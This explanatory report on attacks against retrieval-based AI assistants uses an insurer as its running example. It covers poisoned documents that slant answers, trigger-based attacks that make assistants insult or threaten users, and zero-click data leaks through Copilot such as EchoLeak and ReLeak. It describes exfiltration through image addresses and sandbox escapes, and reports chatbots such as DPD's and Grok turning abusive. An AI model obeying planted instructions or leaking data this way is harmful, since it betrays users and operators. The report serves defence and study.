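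Wu and Saxena tested the third step with WikiCheck, an automated tool that checks text sentence by sentence against Wikipedia. It gave no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in both the planted and the honest passages. Of the rest, it marked 73–79% as supported in the planted passages but only 63% in the honest ones. A filter based on this tool would have favoured the attacker, although the honest passages aren't necessarily less accurate, since a sentence can look false out of context.

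The second premise is the easiest to attack. The employee must avoid writing that firm A is less reliable, because the job records refute it. But the assistant may draw that conclusion itself from the eight complaints, and a checker with access to the complaint rates could then catch it. When a question has a measurable answer, a slanted selection often leads to a false claim. The argument is harder to rebut for questions without one, such as which firm treats customers more kindly.

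One can also accept all five steps but deny that the harm is undetectable. Software can measure balance across a set of passages, as both Yang and colleagues and Wu and Saxena do. The difficulty is choosing a baseline. A baseline of zero imbalance assumes that both sides have an equally good case, and a baseline of last month's answers assumes that nobody had poisoned the index by then. For the repair firms, the insurer has a better baseline in its complete record of jobs and complaints.

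### Checking for diverse sources and missing viewpoints

A simple check is to count how many people wrote the passages behind an answer. If four of five passages come from one employee, the software can warn the manager or limit each author to one passage. The check needs reliable records of authorship, and an attacker with several accounts can evade it.

Choosing passages with varied wording is a poor substitute for sorting them by stance, because five differently worded passages can all take the same side. Yang and colleagues tested a common method that avoids passages resembling those it has already selected. When the planted documents argued against a proposal, this method let slightly fewer of them through than sorting by stance did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), but the answers were more slanted (−0.148 compared with +0.038).

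Their own defence sorts passages by stance. A small classifier labels the top 20 results as for, against or neutral, and the software passes on two for, two against and one neutral. If a side is missing, it searches down to the 50th result. An added instruction warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced. At the highest share of planted documents, the scores were:

| Defence | Planted documents argue for | Planted documents argue against |
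|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced passages only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the evidence, because a warning can't supply a missing argument. At the lowest share of planted documents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Without an attack, the full defence raised a language model's rating of how well answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and barely changed accuracy.

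The classifier can make the problem worse when it mislabels a passage. On a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two planted documents as opposing the machines because they criticised online voting, although they did so to praise the machines. The software used these documents to fill both places for the opposing side, which raised the number of planted passages from three to four. The classifier could make the same mistake with a page that praises firm B by listing firm A's faults.

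Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, removes passages instead of balancing them. It looks for a threshold of similarity to the question above which passages take a noticeably different stance from the rest, and discards those above it. This reduced the bias in answers by a factor of five to nine, depending on the model. But BiasDef also discards honest passages when nobody is attacking, which lowered its score for finding relevant ones from 0.64 to 0.56. The official supplier review could well be the page most similar to the manager's question, so BiasDef might discard it.

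Other measures helped less against the documents on neighbouring subjects in the DiscourseFlip tests. Rewriting every retrieved passage in neutral language had a limited effect, because the rewritten passages still contained the selected facts. When the researchers told the model to stay neutral on the target topic, the attack still changed about 60% as many answers as before.

For a purchase, the insurer can look for missing information without classifying stances. It can list criteria in advance, such as price, completion time, number of jobs and complaints, and have the software search for each one for every firm. The assistant then reports any gaps. An answer that listed eight complaints about firm A and "no search results" for firm B would prompt the manager to ask why.

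### When a balance rule misleads

Yang and colleagues designed their rule for questions without a widely accepted answer and tested it only on those. If the evidence favours one side, two passages for and two against misrepresent it. In Wu and Saxena's example, the assistant describes the HPV vaccine's safety record as well established before the attack. Afterwards, it calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts have concerns. A rule that always requires opposing passages could produce much the same answer without an attack.

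The rule would also mislead the procurement manager, because showing two complaints about each firm would make them look equally reliable when firm B's complaint rate is two and a half times firm A's. Showing complaints in proportion to their number would be no better. Firm A would look less reliable because 40 of the 50 complaints concern it, but it also did 91% of the work.

Reserved places can help an attacker. If nearly all the honest records favour firm A, a planted page that favours firm B faces little competition for the places reserved for the other side. The quota makes the software look for that page as far down as the 50th result, when it would otherwise have to reach the top five. Wu and Saxena expect true but one-sided passages to be harder to write where the facts are settled, which is another reason to use balancing only for questions that are in dispute.

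For the repair firms, the assistant should start with the rates, 40 complaints in 2,000 jobs and 10 in 200. The software can take these from the claims system, where the employee who wrote the wiki page can't change them. The assistant should add that 200 jobs is a small sample, and that 10 complaints are consistent with a long-run rate from about 2.5% to 9%. If the manager asks about something the insurer doesn't count, such as kindness to customers, the assistant can report how many records support each answer and who wrote them.

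## Changes of tone and persona that damage a brand

A widow asks an insurer's assistant which documents she needs to claim on her husband's life policy. The assistant correctly lists all of them, then adds that this insurer usually finds a reason not to pay. The answer reveals nothing confidential, but the widow now has a screenshot of the insurer's own assistant warning her against the company.

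### The parts of a persona

The persona that an operator sets for its assistant has four parts. Voice covers word choice, formality and answer length. Courtesy is how the assistant treats the person asking. Loyalty means that it speaks for the operator. It may admit that the insurer made a mistake, but it shouldn't disparage the company. The fourth part is the limits on what it will say, such as no jokes about claims. According to *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), about 97% of deployed website chatbots are instructed to decline questions unrelated to their data or purpose.

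A persona shift is a departure from any of these parts that the operator did not choose. The remark to the widow breaks loyalty and courtesy, but it may still have been in the company's voice. If the insurer switches to informal language for a campaign, that is not a persona shift, because the insurer chose it. An insurer that never wrote down how its assistant should sound will have trouble proving that anything changed.

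Documents that nobody has poisoned can also change a system's tone. Kang and McCosker (2026) argue in *TA-RAG* that retrieved documents bring their own style into the prompt and weaken the operator's instructions about tone. In one of their examples, a support service for people with HIV retrieves clinical guidelines and repeats the term "HIV patient", although the community prefers "person living with HIV". The answer would score highly on standard measures of RAG quality because it is relevant and matches its source. The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the argument gives the insurer a reason not to assume that every cold answer results from an attack.

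### Rude answers with other causes

A customer can also change a model's persona without a poisoned document, by assigning it a new one in a message. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) calls this role hijacking. It is a form of jailbreak, an attempt by a user to get round the limits on a model.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician from London, tried to trace a parcel through delivery company DPD's chatbot. When that failed, he began to experiment. The chatbot followed his instructions to swear and criticise DPD, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. It also wrote a poem about its own uselessness, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. DPD blamed an error after a system update. Both the update and Beauchamp's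 instructions may have contributed, since the update could have removed limits that would otherwise have stopped the chatbot from complying.

TechInformed reported that Beauchamp's post about the exchange collected more than 25,000 likes. *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reports that DPD disabled part of the chatbot. The reports don't measure whether DPD lost any business, but the company had to withdraw a service and answer questions from the national press because of one conversation in which the customer had asked for the insults.

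The operator's own instructions can be at fault too. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI had told it the previous weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek's (2025) *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Musk said the chatbot had been too compliant with users. xAI later blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored outdated instructions, Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The posts drew widespread condemnation, and xAI had to remove them, apologise and rebuild the system. It froze Grok's account on a Tuesday and restored it that Saturday, Dataconomy reported.

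One of the faulty instructions was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so strangers could change the chatbot's tone without a hidden command. An insurer that tells its assistant to match the customer's style takes a similar risk, especially if the assistant also matches the style of retrieved tickets.

Long conversations can produce persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the personality its developer gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding of significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three open models. The models kept their usual persona when answering practical questions but moved away from it in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings. Insurers talk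 to distressed people every day, so drift is a plausible explanation for a strange answer late in a conversation about a death or a house fire.

An investigator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Where to look | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | Passages retrieved for the answer | Repeat the question without the suspect passage |
| Jailbreak | The user's own messages | Repeat the question without those messages |
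| Faulty operator instruction | Standing instructions and recent updates | Restore the previous version and repeat the question |
| Drift | Length and subject of the conversation | Ask the same question in a new conversation |

A model's answers vary, so each test needs several runs. These tests of tone will not reveal an error if the assistant's persona stays the same, for example when it offers a widow condolences and then gives her a false deadline.

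### An attack that depends on a name

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest experiment on documents that change an assistant's tone. Its poisoned documents take effect only when a question contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or celebrity. At the insurer, such a document could affect only questions about one repair firm. The attacker doesn't have to guess how people will word their questions, and a known-answer test that omits the firm's name will pass.

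Each attack uses one passage with three parts. The first makes the retriever select the passage only when the name appears. The second is a string of tokens that weakens the model's safety training, and the third is a plain command. The researchers found the first two parts with a computer search that repeatedly swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that work best. They ran the search on openly available models whose internal calculations they could inspect.

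The main tests used MS-MARCO's collection of more than 8 million passages and passed five of them to the model. For each name, the researchers put 25 questions to the assistant in each of three runs. They had five objectives, one of which, harmful behaviour, covers both insults and threats:

| Objective | Models tested | Success with the full attack | Success without the tokens that weaken safety training |
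|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Four small models | 67–100% | The same, as the attack did not need them |
| Give a negative opinion of the name | Four small models | 80–96% | 80–96% on two models, 17–68% on the other two |
| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | 52% | 0% |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 28% | 0% |
| Repeat the retrieved passages | Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma models | No single rate; Vicuna copied the most | Not reported |
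| Send an email with the retrieved text | Llama 3 8B | 64% | 55% |

The result on opinions is the strongest, because none of the models gave a negative opinion without the attack. In tests with one celebrity's name, the retriever missed the passage 4% of the time and Llama 3 gave the negative opinion the other 96%, so it seems to have followed the passage whenever it received it. The result on refusals is weaker, because the models already declined 7–57% of the questions without an attack, and in the weakest case the attack raised the rate only from 57% to 67%.

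Insults and threats were far harder to produce. The plain command failed every time on both models, and the researchers had to extend the search to 128 rounds. They then got insults in 39 of 75 answers (52%) and threats in 21 of another 75 (28%), all for a single brand. Chaudhari and colleagues found insults easier to produce than threats, but the two percentages can't confirm this because they come from different models.

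Tokens tuned for one model often fail on another. When the researchers swapped the opinion attacks between Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B, four of the six did worse than the command alone. On OpenAI's larger models, they tested only refusal attacks, which worked on 51–68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11–25% with GPT-4.

The researchers also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers from files on the user's own computer. One document made it express hatred of a games brand, and another made it repeat the emails it had retrieved. These are single examples without a success rate, but the attacks needed only the plain command and a passage tuned on a different retriever. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

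Phantom scored zero in the main tests of the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It may also weaken when the indexing software cuts the planted passage in two, because its design assumes that the passage stays whole. Hu and colleagues found that such splitting weakens several other attacks.

### Evidence from newer models

Few tests measure whether retrieved text changes the tone of current models, and even fewer use commercial models. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) gives the clearest demonstration on a deployed product. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and when the recipient asked Google's assistant about his meetings, the assistant read abuse aloud. They rate the possible harm to the user's wellbeing as moderate and the financial harm as negligible. Their assessment covers only private users, not harm to the company whose assistant is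 speaking.

Larger studies of planted instructions measure what agents do. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Some entrants tried to replace the agent's persona to trigger a harmful action. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models and found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents, but with retrieval switched off.

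Other experiments tested safety limits, which overlap with the limits set in a persona. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions. Without documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer 6–26% of the time. The rate rose to 41–91% when one of the supplied Wikipedia articles contained the answer. With random harmless articles it fell to 3% or less, so irrelevant text didn't weaken the models' limits. However, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that with Llama 3 8B, about 82% of the unsafe answers followed documents that were themselves safe.

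A model's persona can change even without a command. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about a notorious figure into a model's prompt. The model began to answer as that person, and its score for acceptable answers to unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74. The effect did not appear with several other kinds of facts, and the researchers describe it as largely role-play. They also wrote the facts as the character's own answers, a format that company documents rarely use.

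For the insurer, a disloyal remark is probably a more realistic danger than a threat. Developers train models hard not to make threats, and even the small models of 2024 resisted making them, but a mildly negative comment about an employer breaks no general safety rule. No one has measured how often a single poisoned document would make a current commercial model produce such a comment.

### Harm or warning sign

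A persona shift can count as a harm in its own right. The widow received no false rule or confidential figure, but she may still take her other policies elsewhere. DPD and xAI had to suspend services because of the way their chatbots spoke, although nobody is known to have planted a document in either case.

A change of tone can also be a sign of wider poisoning. An insult brings a complaint the same day, whereas a politely worded false deadline may mislead staff for months. In Phantom, the same kind of passage produced a refusal or an email instead of an insult when it contained a different command. If a passage caused the remark to the widow, its author can influence the model and may have planted others whose effects are harder to notice. An insurer that only apologises and adjusts the tone settings would leave any poisoned passages in the index.

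Whether a change of tone matters more as a harm or as a warning depends on who reads it. An out-of-character remark does its harm as soon as a customer reads it. A claims handler who gets the same remark will probably laugh and report it, so it is mainly useful as a warning. In either case, a normal tone doesn't mean the answer is safe, because an attacker who wants people to believe a false deadline has every reason to keep the assistant polite.

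### Tone scores by topic

Suppose software scores the courtesy of every answer from 0 to 1, and the insurer's scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One day, 10 of 1,000 answers concern a repair firm whose name activates a planted document, and their scores fall by 0.6.

The overall mean falls by 10 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.006. The standard error, the typical chance variation in a mean of 1,000 answers, is 0.10/√1,000, or about 0.0032, so the fall is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large roughly every 35 days, so few teams would investigate. The mean for the ten answers about the repair firm falls by the full 0.6. Its standard error is 0.10/√10, or about 0.032, so this fall is about 19 standard errors.

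In general, if m of the n answers in a group each fall by d, and σ is the standard deviation, the fall in standard errors is

$$
z=\frac{m\,d/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{m\,d}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}
$$

If the software files the ten answers under "repairs" with 90 normal ones, z is 6, which is still a clear alarm, but the signal weakens as the group gets broader. An attacker can choose any name as a trigger, so the insurer should group answers by product, supplier and brand as well as by subject.

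More groups mean more false alarms. With 200 groups and an alarm threshold of two standard errors, there would be four or five false alarms a day. At four standard errors, there would be about one every five months, if the scores follow a bell curve. Scores for small groups often don't, so someone should read the answers before declaring an incident.

In this example, each bad answer is six standard deviations below average and would stand out by itself. Grouping answers by firm is more useful for milder shifts. A fall of 0.1 is unremarkable in one answer, but 16 such answers about the same firm would reach the threshold of four standard errors.

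A sentiment classifier may give a kind letter a low score because it mentions a death, so the insurer should compare each topic's scores with past scores for the same topic. It should score loyalty separately, since the remark to the widow could be courteous in form. Neither the sentiment score nor the loyalty score will catch answers that are slanted but polite.

After an alarm, the team can repeat the questions with and without the suspect passage. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison for groups of AI agents. It makes one agent either neutral or toxic and scores only the other agents' messages, so the toxic agent's words can't inflate the result. The insurer should likewise leave quotations out of the scoring, or an angry complaint that the assistant quotes will count as the assistant's own rudeness.

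A company that runs an open model itself can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which represent a trait as the difference between the model's average internal activity with and without it. Software can measure activity along that direction as the model writes. Lu and colleagues also kept the activity within its normal range, which reduced harmful and bizarre answers without weakening the models' abilities. Customers of a commercial model usually can't access its internal activity.

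### Output checks, rewriting and templates

An output check reads each reply before the customer sees it and blocks any that break the persona rules, whereas monitoring finds a pattern only after customers have seen it. The check should receive only the reply and the rules, so that a command in a retrieved passage can't reach it unless the assistant repeats the command. After the Grok posts, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

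The check adds a delay and stops some good replies. Suppose it catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. On the day with ten bad replies in 1,000, it would stop nine or ten bad replies and about 20 good ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. False alarms can embarrass a company too. In *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, Hogg (2025) reported that the bank's chatbot reprimanded a customer for using part of the bank's own name. The chatbot was objecting to a customer's message, but a check on replies could make the same mistake.

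If the software shows a refusal in place of every reply that the check blocks, an attacker can use the check to stop the assistant from discussing a chosen firm. Passing those conversations to an employee avoids this but takes staff time.

In a separate rewriting step, a second model receives the draft and the style guide, but not the retrieved passages, and is asked to put the same content in the company's voice. Kang and McCosker propose a lighter version, which revises only the parts that fail a final check and sends high-stakes cases to a person. Rewriting requires another model call and can alter the content. *PersonaFactory* (2026) rewrote users' prompts in different styles. Stronger styles moved the text further from the original, though the meaning was mostly preserved, and one rewrite added a sarcastic aside. Software should therefore check that the final answer keeps every number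 and condition in the draft.

Rewriting a poisoned answer in the company's style can also hide evidence of the poisoning by removing the insult but leaving the false deadline. The insurer should score the drafts for tone before the rewriting step and keep them for investigators.

With fixed templates, people write and approve the wording in advance, and software fills in details such as a claim number. A planted passage can't change the voice, but it could still lead to the wrong template or a false detail if a model supplies either. Templates suit common questions. In Google Cloud's customer story *DPD UK*, DPD estimated that an earlier chatbot could answer about 70% of queries immediately, such as those about standard delivery times. Customers' questions to an insurer are probably less uniform, and someone has to update every template when a rule changes.

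Templates can also sound cold when a customer's situation doesn't fit them. For the widow, the insurer could use an approved list of documents and have an employee write the condolences.

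## Leaks of confidential data through retrieved instructions

A customer who disputes a claim wants to know the reserve, the sum his insurer has set aside to pay it. Only staff can use the insurer's assistant, so he emails the claims manager and includes an instruction for the assistant. When the manager later asks for a summary of the claim, the retriever returns both the email and the reserve. If the model follows the instruction, it may send the figure to a server that the customer controls while still giving the manager an accurate summary.

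In indirect leakage, an attacker's document makes the assistant disclose data that the person asking is allowed to read but the attacker is not. The attacker never queries the system.

### Leaks that need no planted document

An assistant can also give away confidential data when nobody has touched the knowledge base:

| | Who asks | What gives the data away | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect leakage | An employee with an ordinary question | A planted document that the model obeys | Close the exits and remove the document |
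| Oversharing | An employee | Permissions that let too many people read a file | Correct the permissions |
| Extraction by repeated questions | The attacker | Answers that reveal retrieved text piece by piece | Limit and monitor questions |
| Membership test | The attacker | A difference between answers when a record is in the index and when it isn't | Give the same answer in both cases |

Oversharing can happen without an attacker. Correct permissions don't prevent indirect leakage, but they limit it, because the attacker can reach only the data the victim can access.

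A membership test reveals only that a record exists, but that may be all the person asking wants to know. For example, someone with access to the assistant might ask about a neighbour's disability claim and learn from the wording of the refusal that the neighbour has made one.

Extraction and membership tests usually appear in the logs as a series of odd questions from one account. Indirect leakage may appear as a single ordinary question from a trusted employee, so a company that monitors only the questions will probably miss it.

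### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: the assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate externally.

The insurer's assistant meets the first two conditions by design, because it searches claim files and customers' emails. It can also meet the third, although nobody gave it permission to send anything, because staff usually read its answers on a web page, and a browser has to request an image from a server to display it. The address of that request can contain data, such as a claim's reserve. Willison also counts a link that the user might click as a way to send data out.

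These conditions make a leak possible but do not guarantee it. The retriever must still select the attacker's text, and the model must follow the instructions in it, as happened in many of Phantom's email tests.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open the message, follow a link or approve anything. The public register of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

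In general terms, the attack had five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft's classifier for such instructions lets it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot a work question, and the retriever returns the email along with internal content.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive details and writes them into the address of an image in its answer.
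4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of Microsoft's own services is on the approved list and forwards the request.
5. The attacker's server records the address it receives, including the confidential details.

The email could also tell Copilot not to cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) observe in *EchoLeak*, their case study of the attack, that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link.

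The attacker could take anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so Ravia's team wrote an email that matched many workplace topics. Copilot retrieved the email for various questions, though Ravia doesn't report how often. Like ConfusedPilot, Ravia's work is good evidence that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

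Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". An outsider's text directs the model to information the outsider couldn't open, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign in the email was its reference to data outside the email. A filter could look for such references, but at an insurer it would raise many false alarms, because customers constantly ask staff to look something up in a file.

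According to Ravia, neither administrator settings nor changes in employees' behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the details on 11 June. For about four months after the flaw was reported, customers could protect themselves against it only by not using Copilot, and almost none of them could have known it existed.

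### Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026

Security companies published four more sets of findings about Microsoft's assistants between June and December 2026. Two describe attacks that begin with content the assistant reads. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three new zero-click attacks from the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack by Rubrik's research group that starts with a document. The attacks in the other two, *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) and *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026), require the victim to click a malicious link.

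| Flaw | Entry point | What the user does | Data at risk | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLeak (December) | An email, even if unread | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Confidential content the user can access | An image, a saved file or program code | 17 September, 11 and 15 November |
| ChatMate (August) | A malicious document | Asks Copilot about the document | The user's Microsoft 365 data | A connection from Copilot's code environment | Microsoft's update guide lists it as CVE-2026-32193 |
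| SearchLeak (June) | A malicious link | Clicks it | Emails, calendar entries, and SharePoint and OneDrive files | An image request through Bing | Early June |
| CoSnitch (August) | A malicious link | Clicks it | Conversations, and data in connected accounts | A request to the attacker's server | Mid-August |

#### Attacks that begin with content

ReLeak is the closest of the four to the insurer's case. Its three attacks start with the same kind of email as EchoLeak but send the data out by different routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains which fix applies to each route.

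In one attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. The browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which passed the address to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link whose address included the confidential data, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, adds that the requests to that link arrived one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A check that covered only the conversation would therefore have missed the leak. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124132, on 11 November.

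The remaining attack used the code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as calculations. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Antipov notes that Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. The researchers bypassed the isolation and sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, as critical and fixed it on 17 September.

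Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each fix took between four and sixteen weeks. The company found them using AI agents, which, according to Antipov, wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under the researchers' direction. Attackers can use similar tools, so it is risky to assume that a route for leaking data is safe just because a person would take too long to find it.

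ChatMate also escaped from Copilot's code sandbox, but it gave the attacker more than a single batch of data. When a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, the document causes Copilot to run code that opens a channel to the attacker. The attacker can then type prompts, read Copilot's full answers and decide what to ask next, all with the victim's access. In a company's knowledge base, a malicious document on a common topic might reach many people, although in Lahav's example the user asks about the document itself.

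#### Attacks that need a malicious link

SearchLeak used a link and didn't need to put anything into the knowledge base. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search, which treated text in the link's address as the user's query. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the results in the address of an image. Copilot had a step that made such images harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

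The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites may let it through, as ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned. Varonis' example extracted the title of an email, which can be enough to take over an account if the title contains a security code. Copilot's search could also reach other data, including salaries and acquisition plans, but the researchers did not extract these in that example.

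Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, before Varonis published its findings, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. By 20 August, Cato had reported another attack that sent data out through Bing, this time without needing a click, so the fix evidently hadn't closed every route through the service.

CoSnitch affects Copilot Personal, a consumer product that is separate from the enterprise version, according to the United Nations University (UNU). It therefore matters to a company mainly if staff use the product for work. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the link could make Copilot send out what the user had told it, as well as data from Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar if the user had connected them. Varonis had already described a similar one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which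 Taler (2026) explains in *Reprompt*.

One part of CoSnitch does start with content the assistant reads. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could write instructions into the assistant's permanent memory, where they would remain even after the user changed their password. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later.

An insurer that removed every poisoned document from its index would still have been vulnerable to SearchLeak. Incident counts that classify all of these flaws as "poisoning" therefore exaggerate the risk from documents. However, blocking the channels through which data can leave helps against both kinds of flaw, because an attacker still has to get the stolen data out.

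### Cases from other vendors

Copilot appears often in this research partly because many companies use it, and its many reported flaws don't show that competing products are safer. Willison lists similar findings since 2023 for more than a dozen products, including Slack, Amazon Q and GitLab's Duo chatbot.

One case concerns a connector that lets AI assistants work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can post an issue (a comment on a problem) in a public project. An attacker's issue could instruct the assistant to read the victim's private projects and then include the private data in a proposed change to public code. Proposing changes is a normal function of the product, so a filter for images and links would not have prevented the leak.

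In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison also summarises an attack on Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. The security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in an online integration guide could make the tool collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its own browser. At the insurer, a supplier's technical manual could contain similar hidden instructions.

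### Whether removing one condition is enough

In principle, a company can stop these leaks by removing any one of Willison's conditions. If the assistant has no access to private data, it has nothing to leak. If it reads no outside text, an outsider can't instruct it, and if it has no way to send data out, the data stays where it is. In practice, removing any of these conditions completely is difficult.

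Private data is hard to keep out of an assistant because people type it in themselves. CoSnitch could take what users had shared with Copilot in conversation even if they had connected no other accounts. If an insurer disconnected its assistant from the claims system, handlers might still paste claim details into the chat.

Keeping customers' emails out of the index would have blocked the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose text came in through a link, or an attacker who is an employee, as in ConfusedPilot. The insurer can't treat everything its staff write as outside text without losing most of the knowledge base.

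Filtering outside text protects less than excluding it. Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send 20 differently worded emails for almost nothing. If each independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Exits are easy to overlook, as the three in ReLeak show. Willison's condition covers only communication with the outside, and a dishonest contractor at the insurer may not need that. If his document makes the assistant save a summary of reserves in a folder he can open, he gets the figures without any data leaving the company's network. For a company that worries about insiders, an exit is any place where the assistant can put data and someone without permission can read it.

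Even so, the best condition to remove is usually the route by which data can leave. The assistant needs the other two conditions to do its job, but few claims handlers would miss images from unknown websites if they were blocked.

### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

These findings come from demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts or test accounts. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means that companies were using the product, not that the exploit had a victim.

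Statements about whether data was actually stolen differ in strength. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, while Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of exploitation. For ReLeak, the statement comes from the researchers at Cato, who knew of no affected customers or attacks when they published, according to Faisal and Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). TechRadar reports that Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch.

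*Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, seems to contradict this. It describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm" through the theft of data. But an AI wrote the summary, which the OECD says does not represent its official views, and the events it describes are Varonis discovering the flaw and Microsoft patching it. ThaiCERT, a national security team, wrote more carefully about what the flaw "could allow".

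None of these sources confirms a theft from a customer, but successful attacks would have been hard to notice. EchoLeak could keep its email out of the citations, and several of the attacks sent data through Microsoft's own servers, where outside researchers can't inspect the traffic. Microsoft is in a better position to know, but the statements about EchoLeak don't explain what Microsoft searched or how far back its records go. Skilled people have repeatedly made indirect leakage work on a major product, but the number of real victims is unknown and may be zero.

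The researchers have a reason to stress the danger, because their employers sell security products, and Ravia's article advertises Aim's own protection. But Microsoft evidently took the findings seriously, since it issued fixes and rated both SearchLeak and ReLeak's sandbox flaw as critical.

### Microsoft's position and the researchers'

Microsoft and the researchers agree that a model can mistake outside text for an instruction, but they disagree about how well the surrounding software makes up for this. Microsoft relies on deterministic blocks to stop the leaks that its classifiers miss. When researchers find a gap, Microsoft closes it on its servers, and its advisory on ReLeak requires no action from customers.

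Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. In the company's view, Copilot still can't reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and none of the three ReLeak attacks triggered an effective block. Each new ability, from showing images to writing files and running code, created another way for data to leak.

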